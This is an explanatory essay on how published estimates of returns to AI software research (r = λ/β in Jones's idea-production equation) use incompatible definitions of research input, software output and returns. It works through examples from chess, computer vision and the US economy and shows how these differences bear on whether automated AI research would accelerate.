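# Incompatible definitions in published estimates of returns to AI software research

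## What is a return to software research, and why does the number one matter?

Software progress in AI is improvement that comes from better algorithms, training methods, data and code, as opposed to more or faster computer chips. Savings in computation are the easiest part of it to measure. If a new program reaches the same result as an old one with half the computation, its efficiency has doubled. Image recognition went through about four such doublings in five years. OpenAI found that between 2012 and 2017 researchers cut the computing power it takes to run a leading system, at the same level of performance, to one eighteenth, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) recounts. (Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI.)

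Gains like these tend to get harder to find, because a field can make each discovery only once and people usually make the easy ones first. Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples of one-time gains in AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Developers have already removed duplicated text from the web pages they train on, and they have already corrected the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have also needed substantially more research labour to keep up the same rate of progress.

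The return to research effort, written r, is the number of times software output doubles when research input doubles. At r = 1, doubling research eventually doubles efficiency. At r = 1.4, it multiplies efficiency by about 2.6, and at r = 0.25, it raises efficiency by only 19%. In debates about AI, people cite values from about 0.25, for the productivity of the whole US economy, to about 4, for computer algorithms in general.

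People often read a return above one as a sign that AI working on its own software would make faster and faster progress. The argument for that threshold is sound for one pair of definitions of "software" and "research", but most published estimates use others.

### The equation behind the estimates

Most of this work starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. Economists have since applied it to computer chips, crops and medicine. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, writes it for software as

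(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

A is software output, meaning the level that software has reached, usually measured by efficiency. E is research input, which might be measured in researchers, paper authors, dollars, tests or computing power. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, such as 50% a year. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall speed and makes the units match.

The argument depends on two exponents, λ (lambda) and β (beta). λ is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when research input rises by one percent at that moment. It is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly progress gets harder as software improves.

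In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted the equation to Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers publish its gains in strength and the number of tests they run on proposed changes. They found λ of about 0.39 and β of about 0.48. With these values, if the developers double their daily testing while the program's efficiency is unchanged, the pace of improvement rises by about 31%. The pace falls by about 28% if efficiency doubles and testing stays the same.

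Now suppose the developers double their testing and keep it there. The pace jumps, and then the growing difficulty wears the jump away. Progress is back to its old pace when A^β has grown by the same factor as E^λ, which happens once A has doubled λ/β times. That ratio is the return to research effort:

r = λ/β

For Stockfish it comes to about 0.83. A permanent doubling of testing buys a little under one doubling of efficiency before the developers are back where they started, at least as far as pace is concerned. (Authors also quote other parameters of the equation as "returns", and those do not mean the same thing.)

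### Where the threshold of one comes from

So far the researchers have been people, and their number has had nothing to do with the quality of the software. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of the research and that nobody adds hardware. Let A stand for the amount of research that AI can do on a given amount of hardware, and let c stand for the hardware. Research input is then the product of the two:

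E = c · A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

θ and c are constants, so the growth rate now depends on A alone, and what matters is the sign of the exponent λ − β. Better software does two things to the pace of progress. It supplies more research labour, which raises the pace with strength λ, and it uses up the easier ideas, which lowers the pace with strength β. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) rewrites the exponent as β(r − 1), which makes the role of r plain. If r is above one the exponent is positive, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is below one, software goes on improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. At exactly one the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential.

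The same paper uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 as an illustration, so r is about 1.39 and the exponent is 0.39. Each doubling of A then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes about four and a half and the third about three and a half. The whole series adds up to roughly 25 months, at which point the formula gives infinitely good software. Nobody expects that to happen, and Forethought expects r to fall as software nears the physical limits of the hardware. The acceleration would end once r dropped below one. The equation does not determine how much software can improve before then.

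Still, an r modestly above one matters a good deal while it lasts. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

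### A model with papers instead of exponents

Forethought makes the same point with a toy model. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of hardware and writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers, and after the next doubling it can run four. Each copy still writes one paper a month, and the only unknown is how many papers each further doubling requires.

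In one version the requirement triples each time, and in the other it grows by half:

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers required if the number triples | Time taken | Papers required if it grows by half | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

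Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the workforce also doubles each time, so progress slows only if the required number of papers more than doubles. If the requirement triples, each doubling takes longer than the last. If it grows by half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the whole endless series fits inside eight months. If it exactly doubles (2, 4, 8), there is one doubling every two months forever. Tripling corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and growth by half to about 1.7.

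Progress can still be fast when r is below one. Forethought works through a case with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Whether r is above or below one determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. The initial speed depends on other things, above all on how many AI researchers the hardware can run on the first day.

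### What the derivation takes for granted

Deriving the threshold from Jones's equation relied on E = c · A, which holds only if A measures the research that AI can do. Epoch AI's theoretical argument defines A this way, as the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given number of computer operations yields. Its computer vision data instead track training efficiency, or how little computation it takes to train a model to a given performance. Its data for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, track sample efficiency, or how little experience the system needs. Epoch AI concedes that neither measure exactly matches A. If a doubling of the measured quantity brings more or less than one doubling of research labour, the threshold is no longer one.

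The threshold of one also assumes that research depends only on labour. But AI researchers, human or artificial, test their ideas by training models, and the hardware for those experiments does not grow in this scenario. Epoch AI warns that its simple model overstates the case for acceleration if experiments matter a lot and better software does not greatly reduce the computing power they need. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data they cite suggest that software alone could not sustain an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. However, researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and nobody knows how widely this will work.

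An estimate of r describes how one particular output has changed with one particular input. It carries over to automated research only if A and E mean the same thing in the derivation and the data. A difference in definition can move an estimate across the threshold. Suppose one analyst measures software by its efficiency and another by the square of its efficiency. Every doubling on the first scale counts as two on the second, so the second analyst reports twice the return from the same history.

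Inputs are just as hard to define. Erdil and colleagues point out that for chess, researchers could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one because it starts from a lower base. For the same improvement in software, faster input growth means a lower r.

Tadepalli's more basic objection is that using a single quantity for research input implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. The alternative model separates efficiency, meaning how much research a unit of computing power yields on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, meaning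 the share of research tasks that AI can do. Each has its own return, and progress accelerates only if both returns exceed one. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. The 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so even with these clearer definitions, the data don't establish whether the return to efficiency is above or below one.

### The published figures

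The table below lists six well-known figures and what each one counts as input and output. The rows for the US economy, chess, computer vision and satisfiability solvers (programs that look for a way to make a set of logical conditions true at once) come from Erdil and colleagues. The upper figure for the US economy is an earlier result by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and the lower one comes from a reanalysis of their data. The other two rows are informal estimates by Tom Davidson of Forethought and by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher.

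Greenblatt's figure of 2.3 is a multiple, not a number of doublings. Algorithmic progress rises 2.3-fold, or about 1.2 doublings, when labour doubles. The dividing line on this scale is therefore two rather than one. Greenblatt has since withdrawn the reasoning behind the figure.

| Subject | Published figure | Research input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Number of researchers, inferred from spending and wages | Total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital) |
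| Computer chess | 0.83 | Tests of proposed changes to Stockfish per day | Efficiency of Stockfish at a given playing strength |
| AI software (Davidson, Forethought) | 1.2 | Cumulative cognitive research effort | AI software, in equivalents of running more copies on the same hardware |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Unique authors of papers | Training efficiency |
| Language models (Greenblatt) | 2.3 (a multiple; withdrawn) | Research labour, adjusted for quality and for working in parallel | Algorithmic progress |
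| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | Unique authors of papers | Efficiency of the solvers |

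## Which parameter of the equation is being reported?

Jones's equation has two exponents, λ and β. Authors combine them in at least five ways and call several of the results "returns". To see how much the results can differ, take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the central values in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which simulates AI progress after AI has taken over all AI research.

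| Number | Value | What it describes | How to get r from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.6 | Percentage rise in today's pace of progress when research input rises by 1% | λ/β |
| φ (phi), or 1 − β | 0.75 | Jones's exponent on existing knowledge | λ/(1 − φ) |
| 1 + λ − β | 1.35 | Exponent on software once AI does all the research | Subtract 1, divide by β, add 1 |
| r, or λ/β | 2.4 | Doublings of software per doubling of research input | (already r) |
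| 1/β | 4 | What r would be if λ were one | Multiply by λ |

Every conversion in the last column needs a second parameter, so readers cannot calculate r from a paper that reports only λ or only φ.

If a company permanently doubles its research input, its pace of progress immediately rises by 52%, because 2^0.6 is about 1.52. By the time the pace falls back to its original level, the software is 5.3 times as efficient, because r is 2.4 and 2^2.4 is about 5.3. Using 1/β, which is 4 here, in place of r would give a sixteenfold gain.

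Forethought's β of 0.25 is implied by its estimates of a return and an exponent on labour, not measured directly. Forethought's own return is 1.2, half of 2.4, because it gives labour half the weight in research (α = 0.5) and holds computing power for experiments fixed.

### How returns can diminish while r stays above one

Jones wrote the equation for the absolute amount of progress, not for percentage growth:

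dA/dt = θ · A^φ · E^λ

Multiplying the growth-rate version by A turns A^(−β) into A^(1−β), so φ = 1 − β. With φ = 0.75, doubling the level of software raises the yearly amount of progress by about 68%, which is less than double, so the percentage growth rate falls by about 16%. A φ below one therefore means a research staff of fixed size cannot keep software growing at a steady percentage rate.

r can be above one even when φ is below one, because r also depends on λ. If φ is 0.75, r is 2.4 when λ is 0.6, exactly one when λ is 0.25, and 0.4 when λ is 0.1. The computer vision estimates of Erdil and colleagues are a more extreme case. Their central β is 0.985, which puts φ at about 0.015, but their r is still 1.4.

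Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the condition for an explosion driven by AI labour as φ + λ > 1, and note that others write it as λ/(1 − φ) > 1. They also explain that if φ alone exceeded one, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI. The condition φ > 1 is far stronger than r > 1.

The phrase "diminishing returns" can refer to either exponent. Erdil and colleagues cite two surveys of the economics literature by Neves and Sequeira, who found weakly diminishing returns to the stock of existing ideas (φ) in 2018 and fairly strong diminishing returns to research input (λ) in 2020. The worked example, where r is 2.4, has both kinds.

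Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines r as 1 + λ − β, which equals φ + λ, instead of the usual λ/β. When β is positive, the two versions of r exceed one in exactly the same cases, but their values differ. In the worked example, Ord's r is 1.35 and the usual r is 2.4. The gap can be much wider when r is below one. For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues fitted λ = 1.33 and β = 5.42, which makes the usual r about 0.25 and Ord's about −3.1. Ord's r describes the shape of the growth curve. Zero means linear growth, one half means growth with the square of time, and one means exponential growth.

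A model with more parameters allows more definitions of returns. Tadepalli's return to efficiency is λη/β, where η (eta) determines how strongly efficiency rises as technology improves. It equals r only if η is one.

### Why 1/β equals r only when λ is one

Economists often assume λ = 1 because they cannot determine it from their data. When research and output both grow steadily, a strong effect of research with steeply rising difficulty produces the same history as a weak effect with mildly rising difficulty. The data then determine the ratio λ/β and little else. Erdil and colleagues show that this problem is severe for the US economy, where productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. The 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations for separating λ from β.

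So an analyst picks a value of λ, and β follows from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that Bloom and colleagues put β for the US economy at 3.1 if λ is 1, and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75. Erdil and colleagues let both exponents vary and got higher values for both.

| λ | β | 1/β | r = λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (assumed) | 2.4 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 1 (assumed) | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
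| 1.33 (fitted) | 5.42 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

β more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, while r stays between 0.25 and 0.32. A value of β means little without the λ that goes with it. Someone who combined β = 3.1 with λ = 0.75 would get a return of 0.24 instead of 0.31.

The same goes for the 4 in the worked example. If the historical return had been 2.4, an analyst who assumed λ = 1 would have estimated β at about 0.42, and 1/β would also have been 2.4. The 4 appears only when someone takes a β estimated with λ = 0.6 and then leaves out the 0.6.

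Software data have this weakness too. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90% intervals run from 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and from 0.22 to 4.1 for β, but only from 0.82 to 2.4 for r. They had a single observation of progress in the field and used a prior centred on one for each exponent. The data therefore do little to determine their central β of 0.985 or the φ of 0.015 that follows from it.

Dividing one published central estimate by another is also unreliable. For linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints, the same paper reports medians of 1.26 for λ and 1.29 for β. Dividing these gives 0.98, but the reported median for r is 1.08. The median of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the medians, and here the two values fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

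### Letters that change meaning between papers

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, study how much AI research depends on computing power as against scientists. In simplified form, their equation for the growth of ideas is

dA/dt = B · K^β · L^γ · A^θ

K is research capital, such as computers, and L is the number of researchers. Their β is the exponent on capital and is unrelated to difficulty. Their θ is Jones's φ, but other authors use θ for the constant that sets the overall speed.

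| Quantity | Symbol here | Besiroglu and colleagues | Whitfill and Wu | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on research input | λ | γ, for labour only | λ | λ |
| Exponent on existing software or ideas | φ | θ | φ | 1 − β |
| Difficulty | β | 1 − θ | 1 − φ | β |
| Constant for overall speed | θ | B | θ | δ |

Besiroglu and colleagues' equation uses γ (gamma) for the parameter on labour, while Whitfill and Wu's uses it for the parameter on computing power. GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, uses φ for the parameter called β here.

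Besiroglu and colleagues also collected estimates of γ and θ from seven earlier studies, mostly of patents and national economies. The θ in this collection is φ, but it would be easy to misread as a return. Abdih and Joutz (2006) have a θ of 1.44, so β and λ/β are both negative and neither works as a return. Someone who misread θ would instead see a return comfortably above the threshold. In one of Porter and Stern's models (2000), θ lies between 0.85 and 0.94 and γ between 0.20 and 0.36, so r is at least 1.3, although θ alone looks like a return just below the threshold.

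Other entries do not establish whether r is below one. Gong and colleagues (2004) give ranges of 0.10 to 0.48 for γ and 0.1 to 0.83 for θ. Depending on which values go together, r could be anywhere from 0.11 to 2.8. For four of the seven studies, the collection has only γ, with values between 0.12 and 0.56. These are estimates of λ, and the fact that they are all below one does not imply that r is too.

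### Elasticities and doublings

Some authors call r an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one-percent change in another. Others describe it as a number of doublings. The number is the same either way, because multiplying research input by m eventually multiplies software output by m^r.

At r = 1.4, 1% more research eventually yields about 1.4% more efficiency, and doubling the research yields 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times the efficiency. A reader might mistakenly think that doubling the research multiplies efficiency by 1.4, which is only about half a doubling, or by 2 × 1.4 = 2.8. The second mistake is hard to notice because multiplying 2 by r gives the right answer when r is 1 or 2. At r = 4, it gives 8 instead of 16.

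Loose wording makes these mistakes more likely. Forethought writes in its main text that computer vision efficiency doubled "1.4 times" for every doubling of researchers, but in an appendix it writes "doubled 1.4x", which is unclear. Readers can also miss how large an effect a small number represents. Forethought's earlier paper gives returns of about 5 to 7 for computer hardware, with a warning that they may be too high. A return of 7 means that cost halves seven times, to 1/128 of its original level.

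Some authors use tenfold increases instead of doublings. A tenfold increase in research is 3.32 doublings, so it produces 3.32 × r doublings of software. That is about 4.6 doublings (25 times the efficiency) at r = 1.4 and about 8 doublings (250 times) at r = 2.4.

People can also describe λ in doublings, in almost the same words as r. Forethought defines λ, the exponent on labour, as the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of parallel labour suddenly doubles, and r, the return, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Its central values are 0.3 for λ and 1.2 for r. A reader who misses the word "pace" will confuse the two.

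### Annual percentages and logarithmic growth rates

The highest return in common use, about 4 for computer algorithms in general, comes from dividing the annual growth in algorithms' efficiency by the annual growth in research input. Forethought took the efficiency figure from an analysis of many classes of algorithms, in which the median class became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. It estimated research input from US figures for 1970 to 2014, when programming jobs grew about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold and master's degrees about 20-fold. Forethought treated all three as growth of roughly 7% a year and divided 28 by 7 to get 4.

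But growth compounds, so dividing percentages does not count doublings. At 28% a year, efficiency doubles every 2.8 years. At 7% a year, research takes 10.2 years to double, and efficiency doubles about 3.65 times in that period. Logarithms give the same answer directly:

ln 1.28 / ln 1.07 ≈ 3.65

Dividing percentages overstates r when output grows faster than input, and understates it when input grows faster. The error is small when growth is slow. For the US economy, where productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research by 5.15%, dividing percentages gives 0.27 and using logarithms gives 0.28. The error is larger for computer vision, where efficiency grew by 152% a year, doubling every nine months. Erdil and colleagues used logarithms and got a growth-rate ratio of 1.45, but dividing percentages would have given about 1.7.

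For algorithms in general, the estimated return depends more on the choice of data than on the arithmetic. Using the growth in programming jobs alone gives a return of about 4.4, and using bachelor's degrees alone gives about 3.4. The 28% is a median over very different cases. Close to half of the classes barely improved, and about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. With the same 7% growth in research, the return would be near zero for the first group and above ten for the second. Forethought itself advises taking the figure "with an especially large grain of salt".

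Even when calculated with logarithms, the growth-rate ratio is a reliable estimate of λ/β only when research and software both grow steadily. Erdil and colleagues warn that it can mislead when λ is small, and their worst case is Stockfish, where λ is 0.39. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%. Dividing these rates gives 2.4, nearly three times the fitted return of 0.83, and taking logarithms first still gives a ratio of about 2.1.

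### r sets the direction, and λ helps set the speed

The threshold for r settles whether progress speeds up after full automation, but how quickly it speeds up or slows down depends on λ as well. Each doubling of software takes longer or shorter than the last by a factor of

2^(β − λ) = 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

In the worked example the exponent is −0.35, so each doubling of software takes 78% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress doubles after about three of these doublings.

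Forethought calculated that each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last at r = 0.7. It ignored duplicated work among researchers, which amounts to assuming that λ, the exponent on labour, is 1. Its later paper puts λ at 0.3. With that value and the same r, each doubling takes only about 1.09 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a month, software then doubles eight times within a year instead of five, and becomes 256 times better instead of 32.

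A small λ also slows acceleration. Forethought calculates that with r = 2.5 and λ = 0.3, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles once. With λ = 1, it would take fewer than two doublings.

The evidence on λ is thin. Forethought's simulations draw it from a range of 0.15 to 0.6, independently of r, on the grounds that the historical record bears more directly on r than on λ or β. If r is 1.2, that range puts β between 0.125 and 0.5, and 1/β between 2 and 8. Estimates of r therefore cannot determine a timetable by themselves. For instance, Chan and colleagues' figure of a year and a half for a tenfold speed-up also depends on λ and on how fast software is improving at the start.

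## Is effort a yearly rate or an accumulated total?

Suppose a laboratory has employed 100 researchers for ten years. Its research effort this year is 100 researcher-years, and its effort to date is 1,000. If it now hires another 100 people, the yearly figure doubles at once, but the total takes five more years to double. People describe either change as a doubling of research, though the two have quite different effects on software.

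Economists call an accumulated total a stock and an amount per year a flow. Software has both as well.

| | Flow | Stock |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers at work this year (E) | All the work done so far |
| Software | Improvement made this year | Level of software (A) |

λ connects the two flows, because it describes how strongly this year's improvement responds to this year's staffing. r is about the level of software, so it needs a stock on the output side. Patents are an easy place to go wrong. Erdil and colleagues list them among the common measures of research output, but the patents that inventors file in a year are a flow of new ideas. How strongly that flow rises with the number of researchers is evidence about λ, and it gives no value for r until someone also estimates β.

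### Research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two parts:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as growth per researcher. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes less than one eighteenth as much growth. They found that research productivity was falling everywhere they looked. In the working-paper version (2017), they explain that growth can remain exponential because large increases in research effort offset the falling productivity.

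A fall in research productivity is not an estimate of r, because it leaves out how far the technology advanced in the meantime. If λ is one, research productivity in Jones's equation is θ · A^(−β), which gives

β = halvings of research productivity / doublings of A

For chips, an eighteenfold fall is about 4.2 halvings. Density doubles every two years, or about 20 times in forty years. That puts β at about 0.21 and r at about 4.8.

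Research productivity fell about as much in the US economy as in chips, but the return was much lower because the economy improved far less than chips did. If researchers and productivity had grown steadily at their average rates of 5.15% and 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, the US would have ended up with 27 times as many researchers producing the same percentage growth as before. Research productivity would have halved about 4.8 times while the economy's productivity doubled only 1.3 times, so β would be about 3.6 and r about 0.28.

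Bloom and colleagues obtain their β in much this way, by comparing the fall in research productivity with the rise in A. Growth at any one moment is noisy, so they have to average it over longer periods, which makes the formula only approximate. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the error for the US economy is a few percent. They still recommend never using the method, because anyone with enough data for it can solve the full equation instead.

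Some authors report the inverse, the cost of a given improvement. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It wanted to find the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. It estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and calls this "returns to human effort".

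Comparing that figure with r requires knowing the total spent so far. If the contestants had already put in $250,000 worth of labour, another $2,500 would be 1% more work for a 1% improvement, so the return on cumulative effort would be one. If they had already put in $1 million, the same $2,500 would be 0.25% more work, and the return would be four.

### Adding up the effort

Jones's equation gives the pace of progress at each moment. To get the level of software, multiply both sides by A^β and add up the result from one date, t₁, to a later one, t₂:

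A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ E^λ dt

The integral on the right is a running total of research, with each year's staff raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.6, a year with twice the staff adds only 1.52 times as much to the total. A^β depends on the sum of the contributions, not on when each one was made. The difficulty of finding new ideas enters through β, when the total is converted into software. With β = 0.25, software grows with the fourth power of the total.

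Take those two values, as in the earlier worked example, and a field that started from almost nothing, so that A(t₁) is negligible. "Effort doubles" could then mean any of three things:

| What happens | Adjusted total of research | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Every year in the field's history has twice the staff | 1.52 times as large | 5.3 times as good |
| The same staff carries on until total work has doubled | 2 times as large | 16 times as good |
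| The staff doubles today | Unchanged at first, then grows 1.52 times as fast | Unchanged at first, then improves 1.52 times as fast |

Doubling effort throughout the whole history raises the level of software by r, or 2.4 doublings. Continuing with the same staff until accumulated effort doubles raises it by 1/β, or 4 doublings. Doubling the staff today raises the pace of progress, not the level, by λ, or 0.6 of a doubling.

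The 5.3 and the 16 both come from doubling the number of researcher-years. They differ because, when λ is below one, ten people working for twenty years get more done than twenty people working for ten. The smaller team can build on its earlier results, while members of the larger team duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were one, the two figures would be equal.

Whether effort is a yearly rate or an accumulated total changes the threshold for acceleration. AI research accelerates after full automation if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if 1/β is greater than 1/λ. An analyst who measures the return on total effort in a field with constant staff is measuring 1/β, so if λ is 0.6, the threshold is 1.67. Suppose β is 0.7. Software then doubles about 1.4 times each time total effort doubles. This return is below 1.67, but it would look high enough to someone who compared it with 1,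 the threshold for r. The actual value of r, which is λ/β, is 0.86, so automated research would slow down.

### When the difference disappears

If staffing has grown by the same percentage every year for a very long time, the accumulated total is a constant multiple of the current year's effort. At 10% a year, all the work ever done amounts to about 10.5 years of work at the current level, and both staff and total work double every 7.3 years. If software becomes 5.3 times as good in each of those periods, an analyst will find an r of 2.4 whether they count staff or total work.

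A sudden doubling of staff leads to the same result, but slowly. Suppose staffing in that field doubles overnight and then keeps growing by 10% a year. Compared with what it would have been without the extra people, software is about 2.3 times as good after ten years, about 4.1 times as good after thirty, and eventually 5.3 times as good.

Steady growth is also what makes the growth-rate ratio work. If software improves at a constant percentage rate, the right-hand side of Jones's equation must be constant too. The rising effort has to cancel the rising difficulty exactly:

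λ × growth rate of E = β × growth rate of A

Rearranging gives r as the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio is also close to r if effort has always risen and λ is large, because the latest and largest efforts then make up nearly all of the total.

Many research fields satisfy neither condition. The table below applies the equation to five imaginary fields, each with a true r of 2.4. One column divides the growth of software by the growth of staff, and the other divides it by the growth of total work, with growth measured in logarithms.

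| History of the field | Growth of software ÷ growth of staff | Growth of software ÷ growth of total work |
|---|---|---|
| Constant staff for 20 years | No finite value | 4.0 |
| The same, then staff doubles (measured over the next year) | 0.42 | 3.1 |
| Staff has grown 10% a year for 5 years | 9.7 | 3.7 |
| Staff has grown 10% a year for 20 years | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Staff has grown 10% a year for 50 years | 2.5 | 2.5 |

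The growth-rate ratio greatly overestimates returns in a young field. Software improves quickly because little work has been done before, but the ratio attributes all of that improvement to growth in staff. Right after a hiring boom, the ratio greatly underestimates returns because the new staff have yet to make most of their contribution. Using accumulated effort gives more stable estimates, but they are still too high until the field is old.

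### Forethought's two wordings

Forethought mixes the two kinds of input. Both of its 2025 papers define r by a doubling of cumulative research, but the later one proposes measuring r by how many times software has doubled for each doubling of the number of human researchers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses only the number of researchers in its definition, not accumulated work.

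For computer vision, Forethought's main source of evidence, the switch probably does little harm. The growth-rate ratio of 1.45 and the nine-month doubling time for efficiency imply that the number of authors grew by about 89% a year. If that growth was steady, all past research in the field would amount to about a year and a half of work at the current level, and the total would grow as fast as the number of authors.

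The switch matters a bit more for the estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, where research grew by only 7% a year from 1970 to 2014. If programming had begun in 1950 and grown at that rate ever since, the yearly amount of work would have risen about 20-fold between 1970 and 2014, and the accumulated amount about 26-fold. The return would then be about 3.3 on accumulated work, compared with 3.65 on yearly work.

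A measure of total effort has to include work done before the records begin. In the version of Forethought's toy model with an r of about 1.7, the first three doublings of efficiency take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers. Counting from zero, the running total is 2, then 5, then 9.5. Between the first doubling and the second, the total rises by a factor of 2.5 while efficiency doubles, which gives an estimated return of 0.76. The next doubling gives 1.08. Both estimates are far too low, and 0.76 is below the threshold when the true value is above it.

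These totals leave out the research that produced the first AI researcher. If that research took four papers, the totals are 4, 6, 9 and 13.5. The total then increases by 50% with each doubling of efficiency, and every step gives the correct value of 1.7.

Forethought defends the cumulative definition partly by comparison with experience curves, which show that the cost of a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This pattern appears in industries such as aerospace and shipbuilding, and has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. Forethought acknowledges that these curves measure production, not research, and that much of the improvement may come from workers learning on the job. It also notes that research spending on transistors and solar panels grew exponentially.

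That last fact weakens the argument on the choice between stock and flow, because yearly effort and total effort fit the data equally well when research grows exponentially for long enough. Forethought's other examples, the whole economy and AI itself, have the same problem. A field where staffing stayed flat for years, or fell, would be a much better test.

### Computer chess

Erdil and colleagues had far more detailed records for Stockfish than for any other software they studied: 255 data points for its efficiency, which they converted from chess ratings, and daily test counts from Fishtest, the project's shared testing platform. (A test uses computing power as well as a developer's idea, so this is not a pure measure of labour.)

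The estimate of r depends on the method. Dividing the growth rates (55% a year for efficiency, 23% for testing) gives 2.4, far above the threshold, while fitting r gives 0.83 (standard error 0.15), slightly below it.

A hypothetical ten years of smooth growth at the same rates shows where the gap comes from. Testing becomes about 8 times as intensive (3.0 doublings), and efficiency becomes about 80 times as high (6.3 doublings). Using the growth-rate ratio means attributing all 6.3 doublings of efficiency to the 3.0 doublings of testing intensity.

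The integrated equation can use the fitted values, λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, with θ chosen so that efficiency still rises 80-fold. It then implies that efficiency would have risen about 37-fold even if the developers had never increased their testing, because they would have kept accumulating improvements at the original rate of testing and early improvements were easy to find. The increase in testing accounts for only the remaining factor of about 2.2, or a little over one doubling.

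The same calculation implies that efficiency doubled about every nine months at the start of the ten years but only about every two and a half years at the end, even though there was 8 times as much testing by then. An average of 55% a year doesn't show this slowdown, which is the main evidence that β is large enough to bring r below one.

In reality, Stockfish's efficiency grew less smoothly, with a jump in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. A jump like this can bias the estimates of λ and β if the statistical model allows only small random fluctuations, so Erdil and colleagues used a model that allows sudden upward jumps. Even in their simulations with the fitted model, jumps as large as the one in 2020 are uncommon.

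The growth-rate ratio does not always do so badly. The same paper reports both kinds of estimate for five other subjects:

| Subject | Growth-rate ratio | Estimate from the full equation |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 |
| Computer chess | 2.4 | 0.83 |

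The close agreement for computer vision and reinforcement learning offers little reassurance. Epoch AI explains that for every software subject except chess, the only measure of output was an average growth rate, whereas determining λ, β and θ requires software levels at four or more dates. Erdil and colleagues therefore had to rely on a prior, and they chose one in which steady exponential growth is typical. Under steady growth, the ratio equals r by definition. If computer vision slowed down the way Stockfish did, an average growth rate would not show it.

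### Did testing cause the progress?

An estimate of r means little if research input has no effect on progress. Erdil and colleagues checked for an effect by comparing their model with one in which λ is zero, so that software improves at the same pace however much testing the developers do. For Stockfish, the p-value was about 0.004, meaning that if testing made no difference, the model that includes it would fit at least this much better only about 0.4% of the time.

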